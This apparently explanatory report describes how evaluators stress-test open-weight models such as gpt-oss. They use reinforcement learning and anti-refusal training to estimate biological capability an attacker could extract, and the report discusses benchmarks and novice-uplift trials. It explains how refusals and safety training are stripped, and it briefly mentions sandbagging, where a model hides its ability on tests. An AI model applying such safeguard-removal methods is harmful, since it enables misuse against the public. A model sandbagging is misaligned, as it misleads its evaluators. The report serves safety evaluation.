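# Reinforcement Learning as a Test of the Biological and Cyber Capabilities of Open-Weight Models

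## Why testers train open-weight models on dangerous skills, and how reinforcement learning works

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Open-weight language models include gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the Chinese models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. Open weights have benefits. For example, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But people with harmful aims can also download and modify these models. Most of the concern is about biology, where a model might help someone make a weapon, and cybersecurity, where it might help someone break into computer systems.

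Some evaluators train a model on biology or security tasks, much as an attacker might, and then test it to find out how much help it could give. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it and named the practice malicious fine-tuning (MFT). MFT is a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task through prompting, tools or further training. The training in these experiments is mostly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

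### What a test of the released version misses

Developers have often estimated the dangers of releasing an open-weight model by counting how many unsafe requests it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point to a "key flaw" in this method. The count describes only the released version of the model, which an attacker can modify.

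The flaw matters less with a closed model, because the company runs the model on its own computers and can filter requests, watch for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model if it turns out badly. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can switch the filters off, and nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

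The remaining safeguard is the safety training inside the weights, which attackers can remove quickly. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone the leading safety methods. The best defences have lasted several hundred steps against attacks by other researchers. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo its safety training. Thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled already exist.

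A developer who releases a model's weights is also releasing every model that others can make from them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls these a "distribution of possible downstream model variants" and treats capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for tracking severe risks, had already called for tests that approximate everything a capable adversary could extract from a model. These tests use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

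The term "worst case" is meaningful only if testers specify the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assume a skilled attacker who knows machine learning, has strong RL infrastructure, can collect data on harmful tasks and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do substantial further training on an existing one. They also note that harm could result from benign fine-tuning, since training a model for ordinary science or security work may improve the same skills.

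Even a well-funded test of this kind does not give a true upper limit on a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later, because tools and techniques keep improving. This matters more for open-weight models, since the old weights stay in circulation as techniques improve. Casper and colleagues add that researchers studying tampering have focused on fine-tuning and paid much less attention to other changes, such as merging two models or training one on another's outputs. A worst-case score therefore reflects only the strongest attack the testers managed to carry out, and if their training was poor, a low score is weak evidence of safety.

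### Compliance and skill

Further training can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse, and it can also make the model better at the task. A higher test score could come from either change or both, because a refusal usually gets the same mark as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model refuses 80 out of 100 questions and gets half of the other 20 right, for a score of 10%. If someone trains it only to stop refusing, and the 80 questions are no harder than the 20, its score rises to 50% without it learning any biology. Another model might refuse nothing and rise from 10% to 50% because training taught it some biology. These identical gains carry different risks. The first model had the skill from the start, so anyone able to undo its refusals gets the whole gain. To repeat the second model's gain, an attacker needs suitable tasks, computing power and enough expertise to run the training.

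The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of long written questions about biological threats, and Wallace and colleagues attribute this to refusals. They think the model's later gains in biology came partly from compliance and partly from greater capability.

To separate the effect of compliance from a gain in skill, testers need three versions of the same model: the released one, one that has had only anti-refusal training (training that makes a model comply with requests it was taught to decline), and one that has also trained on the dangerous subject. Comparing the first two gives an estimate of the effect of compliance, and comparing the last two gives an estimate of the gain in skill. Wallace and colleagues built an anti-refusal version of gpt-oss and checked that its general ability was intact, using benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Without that check, damage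 from the anti-refusal training could hide part of the skill.

Comparisons between different models have the same problem. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests ten models on 1,290 phases of software-security work and reports refusals separately from capability. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or a proof of concept (code that shows the flaw is real), including the 157 lower-risk proofs of concept. The three open-weight models rarely refused. MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten times, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five times and GLM 5.3 never. A ranking based only on completed exploits would put those five closed models at the bottom, regardless of their capability.

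Refusal rates also did not follow the level of danger very closely. One closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 93.0% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. Each model had a single try at each phase, and the models did not all work through the same software, so small gaps between them are weak evidence of real differences. The gap in refusals between the open-weight models and the five strictest closed ones is far too large for these limitations to explain.

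Testing three versions can still miss sandbagging, which OpenAI's framework lists as a research concern. A sandbagging model performs differently on a test than it would under real conditions. If it answered every question but held back its ability, it would look compliant and unskilled.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and SFT adjusts those probabilities.

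The trainers collect prompts and pair each with a good answer. They show the model a prompt and the beginning of the good answer, then look up the probability the model gives to the next token in that answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program then changes all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, moves on to more examples, and may go through the whole collection several times.

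What the model learns depends on the examples. A person or another model has to write them, and for a security exercise that takes fifty commands, a useful example records all fifty. The examples also cover only the steps the demonstrator took. They show what a competent person typed after a command that worked, but may include no example of what to do after the kind of mistake the model tends to make.

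### Reinforcement learning and the group-relative advantage

RL needs a task and a way to score whatever the model produces, but it doesn't need example answers. The model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes.

One widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, apply it to a defensive job, matching written descriptions of software flaws and attacks to the standard identifiers that security analysts use. One round goes like this:

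1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task. Alam and colleagues use eight. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A program scores each attempt. The score is the reward, and in the simplest case it is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes a number called the advantage.
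4. It changes the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.
5. The updated model makes fresh attempts, usually at other tasks, and the round begins again.

The formula for the advantage of attempt *i* is short:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

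Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, and their mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, apart from rounding, as they must in any group.

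*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of a success simplifies to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. For six failures and two successes, that is √3, again about 1.73. A single success among eight attempts gets √7, about 2.65. When seven of the eight succeed, each success gets about 0.38. The method therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is useful when the model has found something new by chance. It is less useful when the success was a fluke or the scoring program made an error, because training reinforces the mistake just as strongly.

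*VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage when only the final outcome is rewarded. If the model recovers the answer after forty commands, all forty become more likely, including the pointless ones. Training favors the useful steps only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successful ones. GRPO also limits each update with a rule called clipping. Once an attempt has become more or less likely than before by a set fraction, it stops pushing the model further in the same direction.

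OpenAI has described its RL system only in outline, so the exact arithmetic may differ. The company preferred RL for gpt-oss because, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its training system adds new capabilities while preserving how the model reasons.

### Why the model needs some skill to begin with

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so r_i − mean is 0 for each attempt. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then exactly 0, and the rewards don't change the model. The same happens if all eight attempts succeed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks with such groups "zero-variance prompts".

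How often this happens depends on how good the model already is. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success and at least one failure with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.99⁸, about 0.92. A group of eight therefore contains a success only about 8% of the time, and the computing time spent on the other 92% of groups teaches the model nothing.

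| Success rate of a single attempt | Share of groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Larger groups help if the model can sometimes solve the task. With 64 attempts instead of eight, a task with a 1% success rate gives a mix of successes and failures about 47% of the time, but each group takes eight times as much compute to produce. Training on other tasks doesn't reliably help with tasks the model never solves. In *VeriGate*'s experiments with Qwen2.5 models, many prompts still earned no reward after a full pass through the training tasks.

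A worst-case test is therefore hard to interpret when RL leaves a model no better at, say, professional-level hacking exercises. The skill may be out of reach for that model, or the tasks may have been so hard at the start that the model hardly ever saw a reward. Readers can't tell which from the final score alone. They also need to know how often the model succeeded before training, and how many of the training tasks ever produced a mixed group, with both successful and failed attempts.

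Partial credit is one way to get learning started. In the tasks that Alam and colleagues use, a wrong severity score for a software flaw still gets some reward if it is close to the right one. Eight wrong answers can then receive different rewards, so the advantages are no longer all zero. When a task asks for an exact identifier, a wrong answer often receives no reward. Trainers can also start with easier tasks, give hints during training, or use SFT first so that the model gets some answers right. An evaluator who tries none of these methods may underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

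Researchers disagree about whether RL with checkable rewards, when it works, gives a model new capabilities or mainly amplifies what it could already do occasionally. Alam and colleagues cite studies on both sides. The second view has some support because rewards cannot reinforce a success that never occurs. But a model that has become reliable at easy tasks may begin to solve harder ones, and then learn from those successes. The distinction may not matter much to an attacker, since a skill that works nearly every time is much more useful than one that works one time in twenty.

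### Rewards, tests and scores

A verifiable reward is a score computed by a program that checks the result. Security exercises suit this kind of reward well. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the model has to find a secret string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the program only has to compare the model's answer with the flag. This check takes little compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it shows only whether the model found the flag, and the model may find it by a route the designers never intended.

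Few biology questions of practical interest have an answer that a program can check in this way. Evaluators can instead use a rubric reward, which is a score from a grading model that checks an answer against a written list of criteria. The score is only as reliable as the list and the grading model. OpenAI also used rubrics for testing. For its long biology questions, it compared the grading model's marks with a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the rubric.

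CTFs are self-contained puzzles. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps, so the model has to explore, keep track of what it has found and use one foothold to reach the next. An early mistake can spoil every later step. Ranges are closer to real attacks than CTFs are, but the ones OpenAI used were still simpler than a real company's systems. Wallace and colleagues treat a poor result on either kind of test as strong evidence that the model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, but they don't treat a good result as proof that it could.

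Any of these can be used for training or testing, but the same tasks should not be used for both. A held-out test uses tasks that the model did not see in training. Without one, a high score may mean that the model has memorised solutions. Keeping the tasks separate is harder when the model can browse the web, where it may find the answers. For some of its biology tests, OpenAI blocked a list of websites and inspected the model's attempts for cheating. Held-out tasks can also resemble the training tasks very closely, so a gain on new CTFs does not by itself show a gain on cyber ranges.

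Scores also depend on how many tries the model gets. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single task with success rate p per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If training raises p from 5% to 50% on every task in a test, the score at one attempt per task rises 45 points, from 5% to 50%. At 32 attempts per task, the score rises only about 19 points, from about 81% to almost 100%.

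Which score matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise success. Someone searching for a flag knows at once when an attempt has worked, and can fail 31 times before succeeding if each failure uses few resources and nobody notices. A novice with 32 different answers to a laboratory question may have no way to tell which one is right, so pass@1, the score from a single attempt, is more informative in that case.

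### OpenAI's High capability level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses capability levels to define how much danger is too much, which a benchmark score alone cannot establish. A model has High capability if it can "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", meaning it makes known routes to such harm considerably easier or more likely. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

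In biology and chemistry, the framework rates a model High if it meaningfully helps novices, people with only basic relevant technical training, to create known threats. That help is measured against what someone could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Critical, the level above High, covers capabilities that open a qualitatively new route to severe harm.

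Certain results on automated tests are warning signs that a model may have reached High, but no single score is enough to decide. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs these results with other evidence and makes a recommendation.

High is an absolute level, but for open-weight releases Wallace and colleagues also consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what models already available make possible. A model below High may still be the most dangerous one anybody can download, and a model at High may add little risk if an equally capable one is already available.

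OpenAI's models have become more capable, while its threshold for High has not changed. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's best released models were still well below High in cybersecurity. A year later, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, became the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Both are closed models. The definitions above come from the second version of the framework (April 2025), which OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise.

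## OpenAI's biology training run on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained one copy of the model on biology and another on cybersecurity. Biology was the more pressing concern because OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology that July. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss in biology, and whether the resulting model could do more than the models already available.

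OpenAI compared its maliciously trained gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. If the trained gpt-oss did no better than o3 on the same tests, it was presumably below High too. OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get from o3 with clever prompting. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the trained gpt-oss did not reach High.

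### The assumed attacker

The assumed attacker's seven-figure computing budget is large compared with the cost of training the model itself. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker at the top of the assumed range could rent the chips for such a run, but would still lack the data, the expertise and the many smaller experiments behind a successful one. Wallace and colleagues do not report what their own biology run cost.

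OpenAI gave this imaginary attacker advantages that few real attackers would have, including access to OpenAI's internal RL system and biology material written by experts. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of that material probably takes more expertise than a novice has. But OpenAI's definition of High concerns help to novices. The experiment therefore fits a case in which a capable group trains the model and less capable people use it, perhaps because the group has published it. It fits less well with a lone novice who downloads gpt-oss and tries to improve it.

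### The training

Wallace and colleagues used RL to further train a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. The model practised biology tasks, using a web browser as it reasoned, and the training also removed its refusals. Some tasks involved finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts on this skill.

OpenAI did not expect the training to change gpt-oss dramatically. The model had already been through extensive RL on many subjects, so OpenAI was looking for targeted improvements in biology.

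### The four main tests

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI create two of the tests. The Tacit Knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that people gain by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves, and that outsiders would struggle to look up. OpenAI has never published the questions, so they are unlikely to be in models' training data. A group of experts with PhDs scored 80% when their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer. OpenAI also gives a lower baseline of 63%, the 80th-percentile score among individual experts.

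The other test from this partnership, Gryphon Free Response, requires long written answers about planning and producing a biological threat. A grading model marks each answer against a detailed rubric. The expert baseline is only about 20%, and Wallace and colleagues call it approximate. The released gpt-oss refused a substantial share of questions on this test alone among the four.

ProtocolQA covers ordinary laboratory work. Each question presents a published protocol containing a serious error, describes the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which are harder, and used GPT-4o as the grader. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human baseline. OpenAI's two documents report this baseline differently. Wallace and colleagues give 54% as the 80th-percentile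 expert score, while the model card gives 54% as the consensus score and 42% as the median.

A model might do well on ProtocolQA because it remembers the published protocol. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench partly to avoid this, after outside reviewers asked for more evidence on troubleshooting. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then introduced realistic mistakes and described how the experiment failed. The models and twelve other experts answered the same 52 questions, one per protocol, with short written answers. The experts' 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

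Of these tests, the Gryphon questions are closest to the harm that worries OpenAI, while the two protocol tests are benign but closer to the work of getting an experiment to succeed. None of the tests requires anyone to carry out an experiment.

### Scores before and after training

The table below gives the scores from a chart by Wallace and colleagues, with bars matched to models in the order of the legend. All scores are percentages, and those for Tacit Knowledge use the most common answer from 32 attempts.

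| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before extra training | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss after anti-refusal training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same with browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss after the full biology run | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
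| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Wallace and colleagues write that the trained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but the paper's table shows it 1.2 points worse. The difference is small either way. OpenAI's model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss, also lists o3 as the best model on this test.

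The trained gpt-oss scored well below o3 on the protocol tests, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 points on TroubleshootingBench, and o3 itself scored below the human baselines. This is the main evidence that training did not push gpt-oss past o3. It was more important because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, as noted by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the experiment.

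The Gryphon Free Response scores are harder to interpret. Every model that answered the questions scored more than three times the expert baseline. If the score measured practical ability to make a biological threat, all of these models would be far more capable than the experts, and OpenAI would have had trouble placing o3 below High. Part of the gap may exist because a language model can quickly write a long answer that covers many points on a rubric.

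Wallace and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results many times to see how much a score varies. The text gives no values for the biology intervals, but says that some of the intervals in the study are several percentage points wide. A rough calculation gives an idea of the uncertainty. If a model answers n independent questions once each and gets a share p right, the 95% margin is about

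1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is about 8.5 points either way for a score of 28.2% on 108 questions, and about 12 points for 25.7% on 52 questions. These margins are too wide for comparing models, because all the models were given the same questions and may have attempted them several times. Even so, the full run's gain of 1.7 points on ProtocolQA is only about two questions out of 108.

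Wallace and colleagues report one statistically significant lead over the other open-weight models, on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss scored higher than all three both before and after training. Before training, it led the best of them by 4.6 points, or between two and three questions out of 52. A gap this small can be significant if each model attempts every question many times. That would be good evidence that the models differ on these 52 questions, but weaker evidence that they differ on laboratory protocols in general.

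### How much came from compliance, browsing and biology

Because Wallace and colleagues tested the intermediate versions, the total gain can be split into three steps by subtraction. The figures are percentage points.

| Test | Anti-refusal training | Adding browsing | Adding biology training | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | −1.0 | +8.4 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| Gryphon Free Response | +62.5 | +4.4 | +4.6 | +71.5 |
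| ProtocolQA | −4.0 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +1.7 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +2.7 |

On Gryphon Free Response, compliance accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained (87%), so most of the gain came from skill the model already had. Anti-refusal training did not help much on the other three tests, because the model was already answering the questions.

Browsing helped most on Tacit Knowledge. This is a little surprising because the test covers things that are hard to look up, but the model may have found related facts that helped it rule out wrong answers. Across the four tests, browsing added 4.2 points on average and the biology training added 2.2. Wallace and colleagues similarly attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool when they explain why their cybersecurity run achieved less.

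The contribution of biology skill therefore looks small, but the experiment can't measure it precisely. The full run trained the model on compliance, browsing and biology together, so some of its gain over the browsing version could come from better searching. The text also doesn't describe the browsing version in detail, so it is hard to tell how much of that version's gain came from having a browser and how much from training to use one.

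The gain measured from each step also depends on the order of the steps, because a model that can look up a fact gains less from learning it. If Wallace and colleagues had tested biology training without a browser, the training might have helped more, and adding browsing afterward might have helped less.

The ProtocolQA score fell by 4 points after anti-refusal training, although OpenAI had checked that the model never refused on this test. If the fall was noise, the best estimate of the whole run's effect is the 1.7-point gain from the first version to the last. If anti-refusal training made the model worse at the test and later training reversed this, browsing and biology training together added 5.7 points. Repeating the training several times would help to settle which explanation is right, but the paper reports only one biology run.

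Even a real gain in the last column might not mean the model knows more biology. Gryphon Scientific also helped create some of the training material, so the model may have learned what kind of answer scores well on Gryphon's tests. A test from an unrelated source would be a better check.

The training may also have been too weak to bring out what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and only partly covered the relevant skills. They also suggest that RL may be the wrong way to develop some of the missing capabilities, because many harmful capabilities depend on factual knowledge rather than reasoning. More pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, might supply that knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining text and roughly halved the amount of text from several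 biology collections. An attacker could try to restore some of this text through further pretraining.

Wallace and colleagues partly checked this idea using o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability. OpenAI had not cut back the biology text in o4-mini's pretraining in the same way. After similar anti-refusal training, o4-mini and gpt-oss had similar biology scores. The researchers take this as a sign that extra biology text might not give an attacker an easy gain. But other differences between the two models may hide an effect, and the researchers did not give gpt-oss more biology text in this experiment.

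### Comparison with other open models

Wallace and colleagues tested the other open-weight models in the table roughly as released, without a browser or malicious fine-tuning, although they used prompting tricks to get past the models' refusals on Gryphon Free Response. They acknowledge that this underestimates the worst case for those models.

One result suggests how large the underestimate is. Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that Wallace and colleagues believe to be DeepSeek R1 with browsing, scored 75.5 on Tacit Knowledge, while R1 by itself scored 68.7. The 6.8-point difference is close to the 8.4 points that gpt-oss gained from browsing, and it puts the Perplexity tool level with the fully trained gpt-oss. Anyone who connected a good open model to a search engine could probably have achieved much of what the OpenAI run did on this test.

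Without browsing, gpt-oss had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench. After anti-refusal training, it had the lowest Gryphon Free Response score of the four open models, and Kimi K2 scored well above it on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what open models could do. METR's review discusses the choice of comparison models and thresholds in more detail.

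### SecureBio's outside tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four further tests:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens chosen by experts.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on common laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting in virology. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, OpenAI used the 101 questions that need only text. Experts average 22% on the original test, which includes images.
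- World-Class Biology (WCB) has 70 open questions that only a small number of specialists could be expected to answer, and graders mark the answers against rubrics.

On HPCT, MBCT and VCT, the model must pick out all the correct statements from several, which makes lucky guesses much rarer than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

On average, the trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on these tests, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Yet the paper's abstract says that the trained model underperforms o3, and it still said so when Wallace and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026.

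The abstract fits the results of OpenAI's own four tests better than those of SecureBio's. On OpenAI's tests, the trained gpt-oss averaged 50.3% and o3 55.1%, and nearly all of that gap came from ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. A more accurate summary would be that the trained gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on biological knowledge in both sets of tests but was clearly behind it on finding mistakes in protocols.

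SecureBio also ran tests that the four averages leave out, including longer design exercises, tasks in which the model used tools, and manual attempts to get dangerous help from it. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the trained gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This finding supports the abstract, but OpenAI gives no scores for it.

The lead over DeepSeek R1 is also uncertain. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the released gpt-oss-120b scored 47.4% on MBCT, plus or minus 6.2 points. Averaging four tests narrows the margin, but a lead of three to five points could still be largely noise. OpenAI also had some doubts about the browsing setup it used for R1. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so the comparison omits two of the strongest open models available when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

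Some newer open models score close to gpt-oss on MBCT. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Inkling 1T scored 51.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.7%. A closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 60% on MBCT and 54% on VCT in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The testers used different setups, so these scores are only a rough measure of progress.

### Majority voting over many answers

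An attacker with a large computing budget could ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this on Tacit Knowledge, and increasing the number of attempts did not improve the score.

Voting helps only if the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of three attempts is then right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only about 35% of the time. More votes make both effects stronger. Over a whole test, gains on some questions and losses on others can cancel out.

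The result suggests that the model's remaining mistakes are mostly consistent. The model either lacks the relevant knowledge or has learned something false, and repeating the question does not fix either problem. A novice who cannot check the answers therefore loses one easy way to get better answers from the model.

It does not rule out every use of extra computing time. Voting works for multiple-choice answers, which are easy to count, but not for long written plans. For those, an attacker could have another model choose the best of many answers, or have the original model criticise and revise its work. Wallace and colleagues list selection by a grading model among the methods that might have raised their scores.

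### Whether the scores predict help to novices

The tests measure what the model can do by itself, so they don't show what a novice could do with it. A novice might not know what to ask, or might be unable to follow the model's instructions in the laboratory even if they are good. An earlier critique, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, made a related objection to OpenAI's assessment of o1-preview. On one benchmark, o1-preview did about as well as experts who could use Google, which is hardly evidence that it could not help a novice.

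Two studies from 2026 tested novices directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with either language models or only the internet. The problems came from eight sets, including all four of SecureBio's tests, and novices could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems. The group with language models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

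The novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On HPCT, they performed about four times as well. Four test sets had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with language models beat the experts on three of them. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite safeguards.

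The study was small for such a large result. Ten people without a science or engineering background did the multiple-choice and written tasks, alternating between the two conditions. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, each normally in one condition. Participants knew whether they were using a language model, which may have affected how hard they tried. The comparison with experts is also uneven, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question on the static tests.

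The trained gpt-oss was about level with o3 on the SecureBio tests, and o3 was one of the models that helped these novices. The trained gpt-oss would therefore probably give them some help with the same kind of question. But the novices often did worse than a language model answering alone, so they got less out of the models than the models' own scores would suggest.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial in a laboratory with 153 people who had little experience of working in one. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model a way of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without protocols or teachers. 77 participants were randomly given access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind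 and OpenAI, and the other 76 had the internet without language models. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. With so few successes, the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

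There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps, and more people in the group with language models reached 21 of them than in the other group. After seeing the results, they added an analysis that pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

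The two studies' results probably differ largely because their tasks did. Zhang and colleagues asked novices for answers, which language models can produce. In the laboratory, people also had to choose materials, handle equipment and notice when something had gone wrong. The language models sometimes failed at the written part too. In the molecular cloning task, they often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and their users requested the correct materials no more often than the control group did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

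This makes it hard to estimate practical help from a high score on Tacit Knowledge or Gryphon Free Response. The trained gpt-oss scored close to o3 on both tests, but models of about that generation gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. The control group had search engines, videos and forums but no language models, so it is also a reasonable stand-in for OpenAI's baseline, the tools available in 2021. The weaker results on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench fit the trial's results better, since those tests involve working out why an experiment failed.

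The trial is an imperfect guide to what an attacker could do. Its participants were mostly undergraduates working alone for a fixed period, whereas a determined group could include someone with laboratory experience and keep trying for longer. On the other hand, gpt-oss might help less than the models in the trial because it cannot process images. In the trial, 60% of the participants with language models uploaded images for analysis, although those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

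Neither study tested gpt-oss, and both let participants switch freely between models. They therefore can't show whether a model that scores ten points higher on a biology test gives a novice more help. A trial could test this by assigning models with different scores to different groups. One group would use a maliciously fine-tuned model, and another would use the same model with only its refusals removed.

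## OpenAI's cybersecurity training run on gpt-oss

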